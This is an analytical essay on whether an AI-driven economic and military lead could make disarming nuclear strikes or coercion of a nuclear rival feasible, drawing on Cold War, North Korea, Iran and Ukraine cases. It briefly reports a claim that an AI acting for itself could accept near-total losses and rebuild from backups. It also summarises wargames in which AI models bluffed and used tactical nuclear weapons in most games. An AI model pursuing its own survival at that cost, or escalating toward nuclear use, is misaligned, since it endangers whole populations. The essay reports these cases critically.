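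An automated economy might recover from an attack much faster than today's economies. After losing half its output, an economy growing 30 percent a year would regain its former size in under three years, while one growing 3 percent a year would need about 23. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that an AI could even accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side, because it could restore itself from backups and rebuild. That might be true of an AI acting for itself, but a human government cannot restore its dead citizens from backups. Even an AI with perfect copies of its software would need power stations and chip factories to run them.

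The essay's reply to this reader describes a more plausible danger. Once machines do most of the work, a government has less practical need to protect its civilians, especially if its leaders have good shelters. That government might then take greater risks in disputes over territory or resources because it expects its rival to back down, even though it doesn't intend to launch a first strike.

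## Why some disarming strikes were launched and others dropped

A preventive strike is an attack on a state that is not itself about to attack, meant to stop it from gaining or enlarging a capability. Governments have carried out several on nuclear programmes, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and faced no nuclear retaliation because the targets had not yet built a bomb. No government has attempted a disarming strike on an existing nuclear arsenal, so the evidence about those strikes comes from plans that leaders discussed and dropped.

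### The United States and the Soviet Union

#### The early 1950s

In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. Some prominent Americans called for such strikes in the 1950s, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

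NSC-68, a secret policy review that officials wrote for President Truman in April 1950, rejected a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The officials expected an atomic attack to do great damage without making Moscow surrender, and to leave the Soviet army able to take over most of Europe and Asia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. These objections would have applied even if the United States had known where every Soviet bomb was. President Eisenhower told reporters in 1954 that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

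#### The 1961 study

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union threatened to give East Germany control of the routes into West Berlin. The United States had only one nuclear war plan, SIOP-62, to use if fighting broke out and American troops were losing. The full plan would have sent about 3,400 weapons against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe and killed 54 percent of the Soviet population. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Carl Kaysen, an economist in the White House, proposed a much smaller first strike.

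Kaysen counted 88 points to hit: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 bases where bombers would refuel on the way to America, and 16 points at no more than eight ICBM sites. About 55 American bombers would cross the Soviet border at low altitude in many places. He assumed a quarter would drop out, leaving 41 to bomb the home bases and missile sites within 15 minutes. The refuelling bases would be hit an hour later. The raid itself might kill 500,000 to a million Soviet citizens. The United States would keep most of its weapons in reserve and tell the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that it would spare his cities if he spared American ones.

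Kaysen saw "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success", far short of the near-certainty a disarming strike needs. Planners could target only four of the eight possible missile sites at the time. Under SIOP-62, they expected an average 87 percent chance that at least one weapon would explode at each aim point. At that rate, about 11 of Kaysen's 88 points would have escaped the first attack. He also calculated that even a few megatons hitting American cities would kill 5 to 13 million people. Soviet medium-range missiles near the western border also threatened Europe, and he was unsure whether to bomb them in a second wave or rely on threats to keep Khrushchev from firing them.

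President Kennedy asked his advisers how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. The answer was 5 to 10 minutes if the missiles had fuel and the crews were on alert, and up to three hours on routine standby, according to Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*. Kaysen's bombers needed 15 minutes, so the raid could have caught missiles on standby but perhaps not those on alert. Kaysen intended the raid for use after war had begun in Germany, when Soviet crews were most likely to be on alert.

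The military did not take up the proposal. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers, told Kennedy that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had found the key Soviet targets. But he doubted the estimate that the Soviets had only about 20 launch pads and wanted spy flights to look for more. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not object to striking first but defended the existing plan. Burr concludes that Kennedy was left without a limited option. Kennedy had also lost confidence in the Joint Chiefs and the CIA after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba that April, according to The American Prospect (1994), so he might not have believed them if they had vouched for a limited option.

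Khrushchev withdrew his deadline on Berlin in October and Kennedy never had to decide whether to strike, so the episode is weak evidence that he would have refused. It is better evidence that even a government with an enormous lead in weapons, facing a rival with very few ICBMs, could not find a plan that its own experts agreed would work.

### The United States and China, 1963–64

Until China tested its first bomb in October 1964, the United States could have attacked without any risk of Chinese nuclear retaliation. Kennedy mused about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) cites declassified records showing that the Pentagon drew up plans for air attacks and the CIA studied dropping Taiwanese saboteurs. These efforts went well beyond talk, although Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge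 Bundy, later described all this as talk rather than serious planning.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most careful assessment of the options for attacking China's nuclear plants in April 1964. He judged that American aircraft would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely. A hundred saboteurs could badly damage one plant but not destroy it, and attacking several plants almost simultaneously would be harder still. Even a successful attack would delay China's nuclear programme by only four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences.

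Johnson also warned that the United States might not know all the targets, and he was right to worry. American analysts assumed that China would make its first bomb from plutonium produced by a reactor at Baotou. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the Americans knew about but considered well behind schedule. The plant had produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in January 1964. If saboteurs had destroyed the Baotou reactor that summer, Washington might have believed it had stopped the bomb while China assembled it elsewhere. In late August, CIA analysts still expected no test before the end of the year.

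Johnson had other objections that better intelligence would not have answered. China might have retaliated against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, or mistaken a limited raid for the start of a larger attack. Other countries would have condemned an unprovoked strike. Above all, Johnson thought a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China was vulnerable to American weapons while the United States was still out of China's reach. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later disputed this, arguing that losing two or three of its biggest cities would devastate the United States far more than it would China.

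American officials also wanted Soviet help, or at least consent. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, officials raised it in Moscow that July, and Bundy tried the ambassador again in September 1964, but the Soviets were not interested. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let the Chinese test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". He kept the option of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting. Johnson was running as the candidate of peace in an election weeks away, but Burr and Richelson say nobody can tell how much that affected his decision.

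Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell's proposal and the American deliberations over China as precedents for attacks on a rival's AI projects. Both are good precedents for considering an attack, but neither led to one.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union also had reason to worry about China's bomb. The two countries fought along their border in 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. This case is closer to a disarming strike than the American one because China had already tested a hydrogen bomb and had a small number of weapons, though the Soviet arsenal was far larger.

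Much less is known about the Soviet deliberations. Fuhrmann says Moscow seriously contemplated a strike, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it ever intended to carry out its threats. No reliable Soviet estimate of a strike's chances is public. Moscow had reason to fear that a few surviving Chinese bombs would fall on cities in the Soviet Far East, and that it would face a long land war against a country with more than three times its population. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met in September, and border talks began in October. Moscow may have judged the risk too high, or it may have got the talks it wanted.

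### North Korea, 1994 and 2017

In 1994 the United States had a clear target, the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. International inspectors had found irregularities there, and North Korea had announced it would leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. William Perry, then the US defense secretary, later said that his government was "prepared to risk a war to stop it". American planners were confident they could destroy the reactor, but North Korea might already have hidden enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

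The main difficulty in attacking the Yongbyon nuclear site was North Korea's artillery, much of it close enough to the border to shell Seoul. American officials knew where Yongbyon and most of the artillery were, but according to Fuhrmann, Washington held back partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. A deal called the Agreed Framework then froze North Korea's nuclear programme for some years.

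By 2017 North Korea probably had a few dozen warheads. It tested its first ICBMs that year, and President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". Rear Admiral Michael Dumont, writing for the Joint Staff, told members of Congress that only a ground invasion could locate and destroy every part of the nuclear programme with complete certainty. The Congressional Research Service cited estimates that 30,000 to 300,000 people might die in the first days of a war, even if North Korea used only conventional weapons. Trump met Kim Jong Un in June 2018. Most of the records are still secret, so it is unclear how close the administration came to ordering a strike.

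Disarming North Korea had become harder and riskier since 1994. An attacker now had to find dozens of warheads and their launchers instead of one complex, and any it missed could have hit Seoul or Tokyo. But North Korea's artillery was enough to make an attack unattractive even before the country had a usable nuclear weapon.

### Strikes that went ahead

#### Iraq and Syria

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in June 1981 and a Syrian reactor at al Kibar in September 2007. Each country's programme depended on one main facility, neither country was about to build a bomb, and neither could do much to retaliate against Israel. The raid on Osiraq killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. The Syrian reactor had not started operating, and Syria bulldozed the remains.

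Destroying the building did not necessarily end the programme. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1991, it left some untouched because it did not know they existed or where they were. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

The Syrian case is also a rare one in which two governments considered striking the same target and decided differently. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush recalled in his memoirs that the air force could have destroyed it easily, but he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning or an announced justification. He also wanted his intelligence agencies to confirm that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, and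 they would not. Olmert saw the reactor as a threat to Israel's existence and ordered the strike. Few leaders condemned him, so Bush had probably overestimated the political backlash, at least against Israel.

#### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's programme was a much bigger target. Israel and the United States bombed it during the 12-day war of June 2025 and attacked nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant known to be operating, and only a newly declared plant at Isfahan is unaccounted for, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد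 سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026)).

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. By the agency's rule of thumb, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have not been able to check the stock since. They visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to other facilities, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

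Iran declared the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites* that diplomats suspect the plant is in tunnels near where Iran stores some of its uranium enriched to 60 percent, but that nobody has confirmed its location or condition. Satellites have recorded vehicles moving near the tunnels.

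The stock may be buried under rubble, or Iran may have moved some of it. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly notes that the IAEA's inability to verify the material is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. American and Israeli spies may also know more than the inspectors. Still, the attackers controlled the air and had intelligence good enough to find individual generals, and 17 months later there was no public proof of where the most important material was. An attacker can tolerate that uncertainty about uranium that still needs months of work, but if ten finished warheads were missing, it might lose a city the same day.

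Iran could retaliate only with conventional weapons. Its missiles killed Israelis and damaged bases, but Israel and the United States judged such harm bearable, partly because they expected to intercept most of the missiles.

### What the dataset of strikes shows

It is easy to cherry-pick historical cases. To avoid this, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically what distinguished these cases.

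States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of military retaliation deterred attackers, and little sign that international condemnation did. Governments that felt threatened enough would accept serious consequences. Preventive attacks may also be becoming more common. Horschig's dataset for *Turning a Blind Eye* shows an overall rise between 1942 and 2023.

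The finding about retaliation seems to contradict the cases. Fuhrmann himself says in his survey that the likely military consequences helped stop the United States from bombing China and North Korea. He adds that India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. Indira Gandhi had approved a raid but called it off at the last minute.

Both can be true, because fear of retaliation may decide a few cases without showing up as a general pattern. A test of whether states seriously consider attacking also cannot detect when that fear later stops a leader from approving the attack. For example, it would still count a strike that a president seriously considered but rejected because of North Korean artillery within range of Seoul.

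More importantly, the targets in the dataset had no nuclear weapons. The results suggest that a leading state would accept conventional retaliation if it felt threatened enough, but they cannot show whether it would risk nuclear retaliation.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, even though Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads. Ukrainian agents smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in trucks, parked the trucks near several air bases and launched the drones by remote control. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Russia lost roughly a tenth of its strategic bombers.

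Russia's published doctrine allows it to consider nuclear use if an enemy attacks military sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. When its nuclear forces were attacked, Russia responded with large conventional missile and drone attacks instead. This is a problem for the view that nuclear forces are too dangerous to attack.

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers probably did not provoke nuclear retaliation because Russia kept its deterrent. The attack did not touch Russia's ICBMs and submarines, which carry most of its deployed warheads. Russia had also been using the same bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had a good reason to destroy them that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. And Ukraine had no second wave that could have destroyed the rest of the arsenal. If the United States had sent the drones, Russia would have had to consider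 whether they were the start of a disarming strike.

The attack suggests that a state can lose part of its nuclear force without treating the loss as grounds for nuclear retaliation, so an attacker might be able to disarm a rival slowly. Seven raids that each destroyed a tenth of the remaining bombers would roughly halve the fleet, and no single raid would seem worth a nuclear war. A leading state with cheap AI-guided drones might try this against missile trucks, possibly through a proxy.

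But slow attrition gives up the surprise that a disarming strike relies on. After the first raid, the lagging state could shelter or disperse its forces, and it would know that it was running out of time. Attrition also leaves intact any submarine that the attacker cannot find.

### Which objections better intelligence would remove

The lagging state's safety depends partly on why earlier governments decided against disarming strikes. If they did so mainly because they could not find the targets, AI could lead a future government to decide differently. The table separates the problems that perfect intelligence would have solved from those that would have remained. It leaves out the Soviet deliberations of 1969 because the record is too thin.

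| Strike that leaders considered and dropped | Solved by perfect intelligence | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| United States on the Soviet Union, early 1950s | Where to find the Soviet bombs | Soviet army within reach of Western Europe, moral refusal, no way to force a surrender |
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1961 | Unlocated missile sites, the whereabouts of bombers and submarines | Missiles that could launch within minutes, Europe in range |
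| United States on China, 1963–64 | Wrongly identified and unknown plants | Taiwan and American bases in range, a delay of only a few years, Soviet refusal |
| United States on North Korea, 1994 | Possible hidden plutonium | Artillery in range of Seoul |
| United States on North Korea, 2017 | Hidden warheads and launchers | Artillery in range of Seoul, the cost of a wider war |
| United States on Syria, 2007 | Doubt about the purpose of the reactor | Expected political blowback |

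Targets that planners could not locate mattered in nearly every case, but they were seldom the only serious objection. Bush's decision on Syria, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, is the one that better intelligence alone might most plausibly have changed. In 1961, knowing every missile site would have made Kaysen's plan much stronger, but it would still have been a plan for a war that had not begun.

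Better weapons might overcome some of the other objections. A state that could destroy thousands of North Korean guns in a few minutes, or stop most of their shells, would have less reason to fear for Seoul. Better weapons may also weaken moral objections. Kaysen wanted a raid that killed perhaps half a million people because he doubted that a president would order a plan that killed more than half of the Soviet population. Very accurate low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths further, and leaders who would never order a massacre might find a smaller attack easier to justify.

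The aftermath of a strike is harder to deal with by technical means. The United States expected a strike to delay China's nuclear program by four or five years, and the United States and Israel were bombing Iranian nuclear sites again within nine months of their earlier strikes. After destroying an arsenal, the leading state would have to keep its rival from rebuilding, perhaps by occupying the country or by bombing it whenever a new factory appeared. It would need other powers to tolerate this. Governments planning much smaller attacks have repeatedly sought a partner or permission. Washington asked Moscow about attacking China, Moscow sounded out Washington about China and later about South Africa, and Israel asked Washington to bomb Syria. A state far ahead of everyone might not need help, but the other nuclear powers would have good reason to fear that they were next.

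The pressure to act may also differ from the earlier cases. In 1964 the United States was about to lose its chance to attack China before it had nuclear weapons. A state whose AI lead was growing could wait, since the attack would become easier every year. The danger might be greater when the leading state thought its rival was about to catch up.

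## Whether superiority coerces when the deterrent is intact

A leading state that decides against a disarming strike can still use its superiority to make threats. Even if its rival's deterrent is intact, so that both sides expect many of the rival's warheads to get through, the leading state could do far more harm than it would suffer. It may hope that this imbalance is enough to win concessions.

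### Why compellence is harder than deterrence

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that it is harder to make a state do something than to stop it from acting. A state can deter an attack by announcing its threat and waiting, but to compel another state it has to make the first move. Schelling thought this made compellent threats less believable, as Sechser explains in *Militarized Compellent Threats*. Compellence also needs a deadline. If Washington tells North Korea not to invade the South, the threat can stand for decades. But if Washington tells Kim Jong Un to hand over his warheads by June and he refuses, it has to start a war or admit that it was bluffing.

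The target also has to believe that giving in will end the matter. That is hardest to believe when the demand is for disarmament, because a regime without its warheads would struggle to resist the next demand. North Korean officials have cited Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and was overthrown in 2011 by rebels with Western air support.

### Resolve and the cost of war

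When two nuclear states confront each other, neither can sensibly threaten to start an all-out war, but each can let the crisis become more dangerous. Schelling described this as a competition in risk-taking, which the side willing to run the greater risk should win. In rough form, a state holds out as long as

r × W < L

where r is the chance that holding out leads to nuclear war, W is what that war would cost the state, and L is what it would lose by giving in. The greatest risk it will accept is therefore L/W.

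Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis thought that resolve matters more than the balance of forces. Once each side can destroy the other's cities, W is enormous for both, and extra warheads hardly change it. The side that cares more about the dispute then usually wins. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) defends a similar position against calls for the United States to seek superiority so that it can make China and Russia back down.

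Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, agrees that resolve decides crises but argues that superiority increases resolve. A state with the larger arsenal should suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a greater risk of one. The table illustrates both arguments with invented numbers in arbitrary units.

| Situation | Most risk the leading state accepts | Most risk the lagging state accepts | Who should give way |
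|---|---|---|---|
| War costs both sides 100, and the lagging state cares three times as much | 1/100 = 1% | 3/100 = 3% | Leading state |
| Superiority halves the leading state's cost | 1/50 = 2% | 3% | Leading state |
| Superiority cuts that cost to a fifth | 1/20 = 5% | 3% | Lagging state |
| Same, but the demand is for disarmament | 5% | 50/100 = 50% | Leading state |

Kroenig's mechanism can therefore work while the deterrent is intact, but only if superiority greatly reduces the damage the stronger state would suffer and its demand is limited. A defence that saves 16 of 20 cities adds little to the resolve of a leader who thinks losing four is almost as bad as losing all 20.

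### What the statistics show

Kroenig tested his theory on 52 pairs of states in nuclear crises. States with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional strength and for which states get into crises. He also found some evidence that political stakes matter. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald reached a similar conclusion about superiority from three historical crises, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

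The 52 pairs come from only 20 crises, because a crisis involving several nuclear states produces several pairs. *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) reports that the superior and inferior sides prevailed at similar rates in those 20 crises. If every crisis had one winner, the superior side would have to win 15 of the 20 before a standard statistical test could reject the hypothesis that the two sides were equally likely to win.

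With so few cases, a handful of debatable outcomes can change the result. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had far more warheads and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. But the United States was also much stronger at sea around Cuba, and it secretly promised to remove its own missiles from Turkey. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev tested how sensitive Kroenig's result was. As their title suggests, they put more weight on whether a state's weapons would survive an attack than on whether it has more than its rival.

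In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 compellent threats that states backed with military force between 1918 and 2001, including threats against states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear states' threats were no more likely to succeed than those of other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are poor tools for conquering territory, and a state that used them to punish another would also harm its own interests.

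| State making the threat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Any nuclear state | 20% (10 successes) |
| Nuclear state whose target has no nuclear weapons | 16% |
| State without nuclear weapons | about 32% |

These figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book. Ten successes at a 20 percent rate imply about 50 threats by nuclear states. Their success rate was 12 points lower than that of other states, but the margin of error is about 13 points, so nuclear weapons may not make threats any less effective. A large benefit still looks unlikely unless something about the sample hides it. The data also provide little evidence about explicit nuclear threats, which states have rarely attached to such demands, according to *Standoffs*, a chapter of the book.

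#### What the samples leave out

A weak state that expects to lose may give way before a crisis begins, so its concession goes uncounted. Strong states may also demand more. If a strong state demands a province, a weak one demands a village, and each succeeds half the time, their success rates are equal even though the strong state gains far more. Both studies adjusted for selection, but statistical adjustment cannot recover demands that governments made privately and never recorded.

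Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think a selection problem has misled both sides of the debate over nuclear superiority. When a crisis develops gradually, states that expect to lose drop out. Those that remain are well matched, so nobody can predict the winner. When a threat comes as a surprise, the target has had no chance to drop out, and a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help the state making the threat. Their earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found that about 30 percent of nuclear compellent threats succeeded.

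An AI lead that grows slowly gives the lagging state time to avoid disputes it would lose, but a sudden breakthrough could let the leading state surprise a rival that thought itself an equal. In that case, the past record may underestimate how well threats would work.

The size of the gap may also matter. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* presents statistical evidence that superiority is associated with victory when two arsenals are similar in size but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* adds that nuclear states are no less likely to start a crisis against an opponent with a superior arsenal. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) describes the statistical results as conflicting. One likely reason is that nuclear crises do not all work the same way, as *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019)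 argues, so the results depend on which crises researchers include and how they code them.

### Many small demands

A leading state might avoid a contest of resolve by keeping each demand too small to be worth a nuclear war. Schelling compared such "salami tactics" to a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, without ever clearly disobeying. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines the United States using similar tactics over Taiwan, building overwhelming conventional strength with AI while it presses China for one concession at a time. Propaganda and deniable attacks on China's economy might help.

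The main danger of this strategy, according to the essay, is that nobody can reliably predict when a rival will consider a demand worth a nuclear war. A leader may tolerate a great deal and then react violently to a minor provocation that offends his honour or makes him fear for his regime. If each demand carries a 2 percent chance of setting off a nuclear war, 20 demands carry a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.98^20). The risk of each demand probably also rises over time, because early successes encourage the leading state while its rival runs out of things it can bear to lose.

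The lagging government may not know at what point it would use nuclear weapons until an adversary reaches that point. It also has reason to keep the threshold vague, or to threaten automatic retaliation. In 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, said Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory or destroyed a large part of its army or air force, but he did not say how large a part.

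#### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it described as terrorist camps, and Pakistan claimed to have shot down several Indian aircraft. By 10 May India was hitting Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of Pakistan's army and nuclear planning staff. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that day.

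Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons, but the fighting lasted only four days and India stopped far short of Kidwai's conditions for using them. The ceasefire included no public promise by Pakistan to stop supporting militants, which was India's main demand.

#### Ukraine in Kursk

Ukraine went further in one respect by occupying a nuclear power's territory. Its troops entered Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024, and within weeks Ukraine claimed control of nearly 1,300 square kilometres. No foreign army had held Russian land since the Second World War. In November President Putin approved a revised doctrine that allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack posing a "critical threat" to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. Ukrainian soldiers were still in Kursk and stayed for months afterwards. Russia recaptured most of the area in March 2025 with the help of North Korean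 troops, without using nuclear weapons.

Kursk shows that a nuclear power can tolerate an invasion, at least a small one by a weaker neighbour. The occupied area was less than one ten-thousandth of Russia, and Ukraine could not have marched on Moscow. The occupation also did not compel Russia to give anything up. When President Zelensky proposed exchanging the occupied area for Ukrainian land under Russian control, the Kremlin refused.

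Both attackers had to limit themselves. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that to coerce a nuclear rival by conventional means, a state must win while restraining itself, which makes winning harder. Opportunities should therefore be rare. AI might create more of them if it let the leading state achieve a limited aim quickly and precisely. But the lagging state would fear an advance of the same size more if the army making it could plainly go further.

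### If the lagging state suspects its arsenal is vulnerable

A state can be unsure whether its deterrent is intact even when it is. For example, the leading state might announce a breakthrough in tracking submarines, and the lagging state might be unable to tell whether the claim is true.

The argument for expecting concessions is that nuclear war now looks worse for the lagging state and less damaging to its rival. The leading state may take greater risks, and the lagging state may be destroyed without doing much damage in return. According to *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, a vastly inferior state will therefore usually give way before a crisis begins. The Carnegie Endowment quotes Lieber and Press as saying that neither superpower was willing to risk falling behind during the Cold War, which suggests that both governments thought inferiority would harm them.

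*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* predicts that when a demand threatens the regime's survival, the weaker side will raise the risk of nuclear war until its opponent backs down, because giving way would be no safer than resisting. If the lagging state fears for its arsenal, it could also disperse its missiles, authorize more officers to launch them, or fire before it loses them.

Whether the lagging state concedes or resists probably depends on the demand. A government that doubts its submarines are safe might give up its claim to a reef, but it is much less likely to give up the submarines. Timing also matters, because a state that expects to fix the problem within a year has reason to concede and buy time, while one that expects to become weaker every month may prefer to resist now. A leading state that exaggerated its capabilities could therefore win a small concession or provoke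 a very dangerous crisis.

### Simulated crises with AI models

Because there have been so few nuclear crises, some researchers have begun to simulate them with AI models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

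Threats usually failed. The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 77 of them (27 percent). Opponents de-escalated even less often after tactical nuclear weapons were used, in 4 of 28 cases (14 percent), although Payne gives 18 percent elsewhere in the paper. De-escalation meant only less aggression, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one.

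The game's design helps explain this. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. The models also read in their scenarios that backing down would lose them allies or that defeat would destroy their regime. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them, so the overall rate mostly reflects how opponents responded to one model that often bluffed. The rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often models de-escalated without being threatened.

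The best reason to doubt that governments would behave this way is that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, while no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The models had no cities to lose, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings with confidence.

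In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay thinks Payne's games offer limited insight into real crises. He gave an AI model military doctrine and historical cases, then ran hundreds of simulations of more specific conflicts, such as an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to enter the conflict when one side was about to lose the regional war, well before that side's own state was in danger. These simulations are also weak evidence about how governments would behave, although Keay says exercises with human players had similar results. If he is right, a leading state could provoke nuclear use by winning a regional war too decisively, even if it had promised to leave the regime alone.

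## Sanctions, subversion and propaganda against nuclear-armed regimes

A leading state may make no military demands and instead try to impoverish its rival, help the regime's domestic opponents or turn the population against it.

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments impose to change another state's behaviour. *International Sanctions against Violent Actors* (Peksen, 2022) lists stopping repression, military aggression and the production of weapons of mass destruction among their purposes. Subversion means weakening or replacing a government by working through people inside the country, for example by arming rebels or backing a coup. States usually do this by covert action, which they plan so that they can deny responsibility. Political warfare uses propaganda, disinformation (deliberate falsehoods) or leaks of stolen documents for the same ends.

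### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear weapons may make these smaller conflicts more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that when two states each have a secure second strike, neither expects the other to start a nuclear war, so both may feel freer to use lesser kinds of force. This argument is known as the stability-instability paradox.

Suppose a nuclear war would do a state a million units of harm, and a leaflet campaign raises the chance of war by one in ten million. The expected harm is 0.1 units, so even a slightly useful campaign is worth running. The target's nuclear weapons do little to deter it, because nobody will believe a threat to risk a million units of harm over leaflets that do 10.

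The paradox works only if both sides expect a small conflict to stay small. Otherwise nuclear weapons should discourage small conflicts too, and there is some evidence that they do. *Does the bomb really embolden* reanalyses earlier statistics and finds that nuclear-armed states are less likely than others to be the targets of military disputes. IGCC, a University of California research institute, has published an author's summary of what is probably the same research. The summary defines these disputes as threatening, displaying or using force, and adds that nuclear states start no more of them than other states do.

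That definition leaves out sanctions and most covert action, which an attacker might use more if it avoids military threats against a nuclear state.

It is hard to test whether nuclear weapons protect a state from sanctions, because building the weapons often provokes them. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests, and the UN sanctioned North Korea after its first test in 2006. Vulnerability to outside pressure also affects which states get the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection and gave up their nuclear programmes under American pressure, while countries with less to lose went ahead. If sanctions seldom work against nuclear states, this may be partly because the states most vulnerable to sanctions never built the bomb.

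### Sanctions on North Korea and Russia

In 2017 the UN Security Council banned most of North Korea's exports, including coal, seafood and textiles, and capped its oil imports. The country's exports fell by more than 80 percent the next year. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the main sanctions were lifted, and President Trump refused. The sanctions had evidently hurt enough to give Washington bargaining power, but Kim did not offer to give up his warheads.

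Enforcement later weakened. In March 2024 Russia, which had been buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

Russia has faced broad sanctions since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, restricted sales of chips and tried to cap the price of its oil. The Russian economy shrank slightly that year and then grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two, helped by military spending and by oil sales to China and India. The sanctions made the war more expensive for Russia, but they did not make President Putin withdraw.

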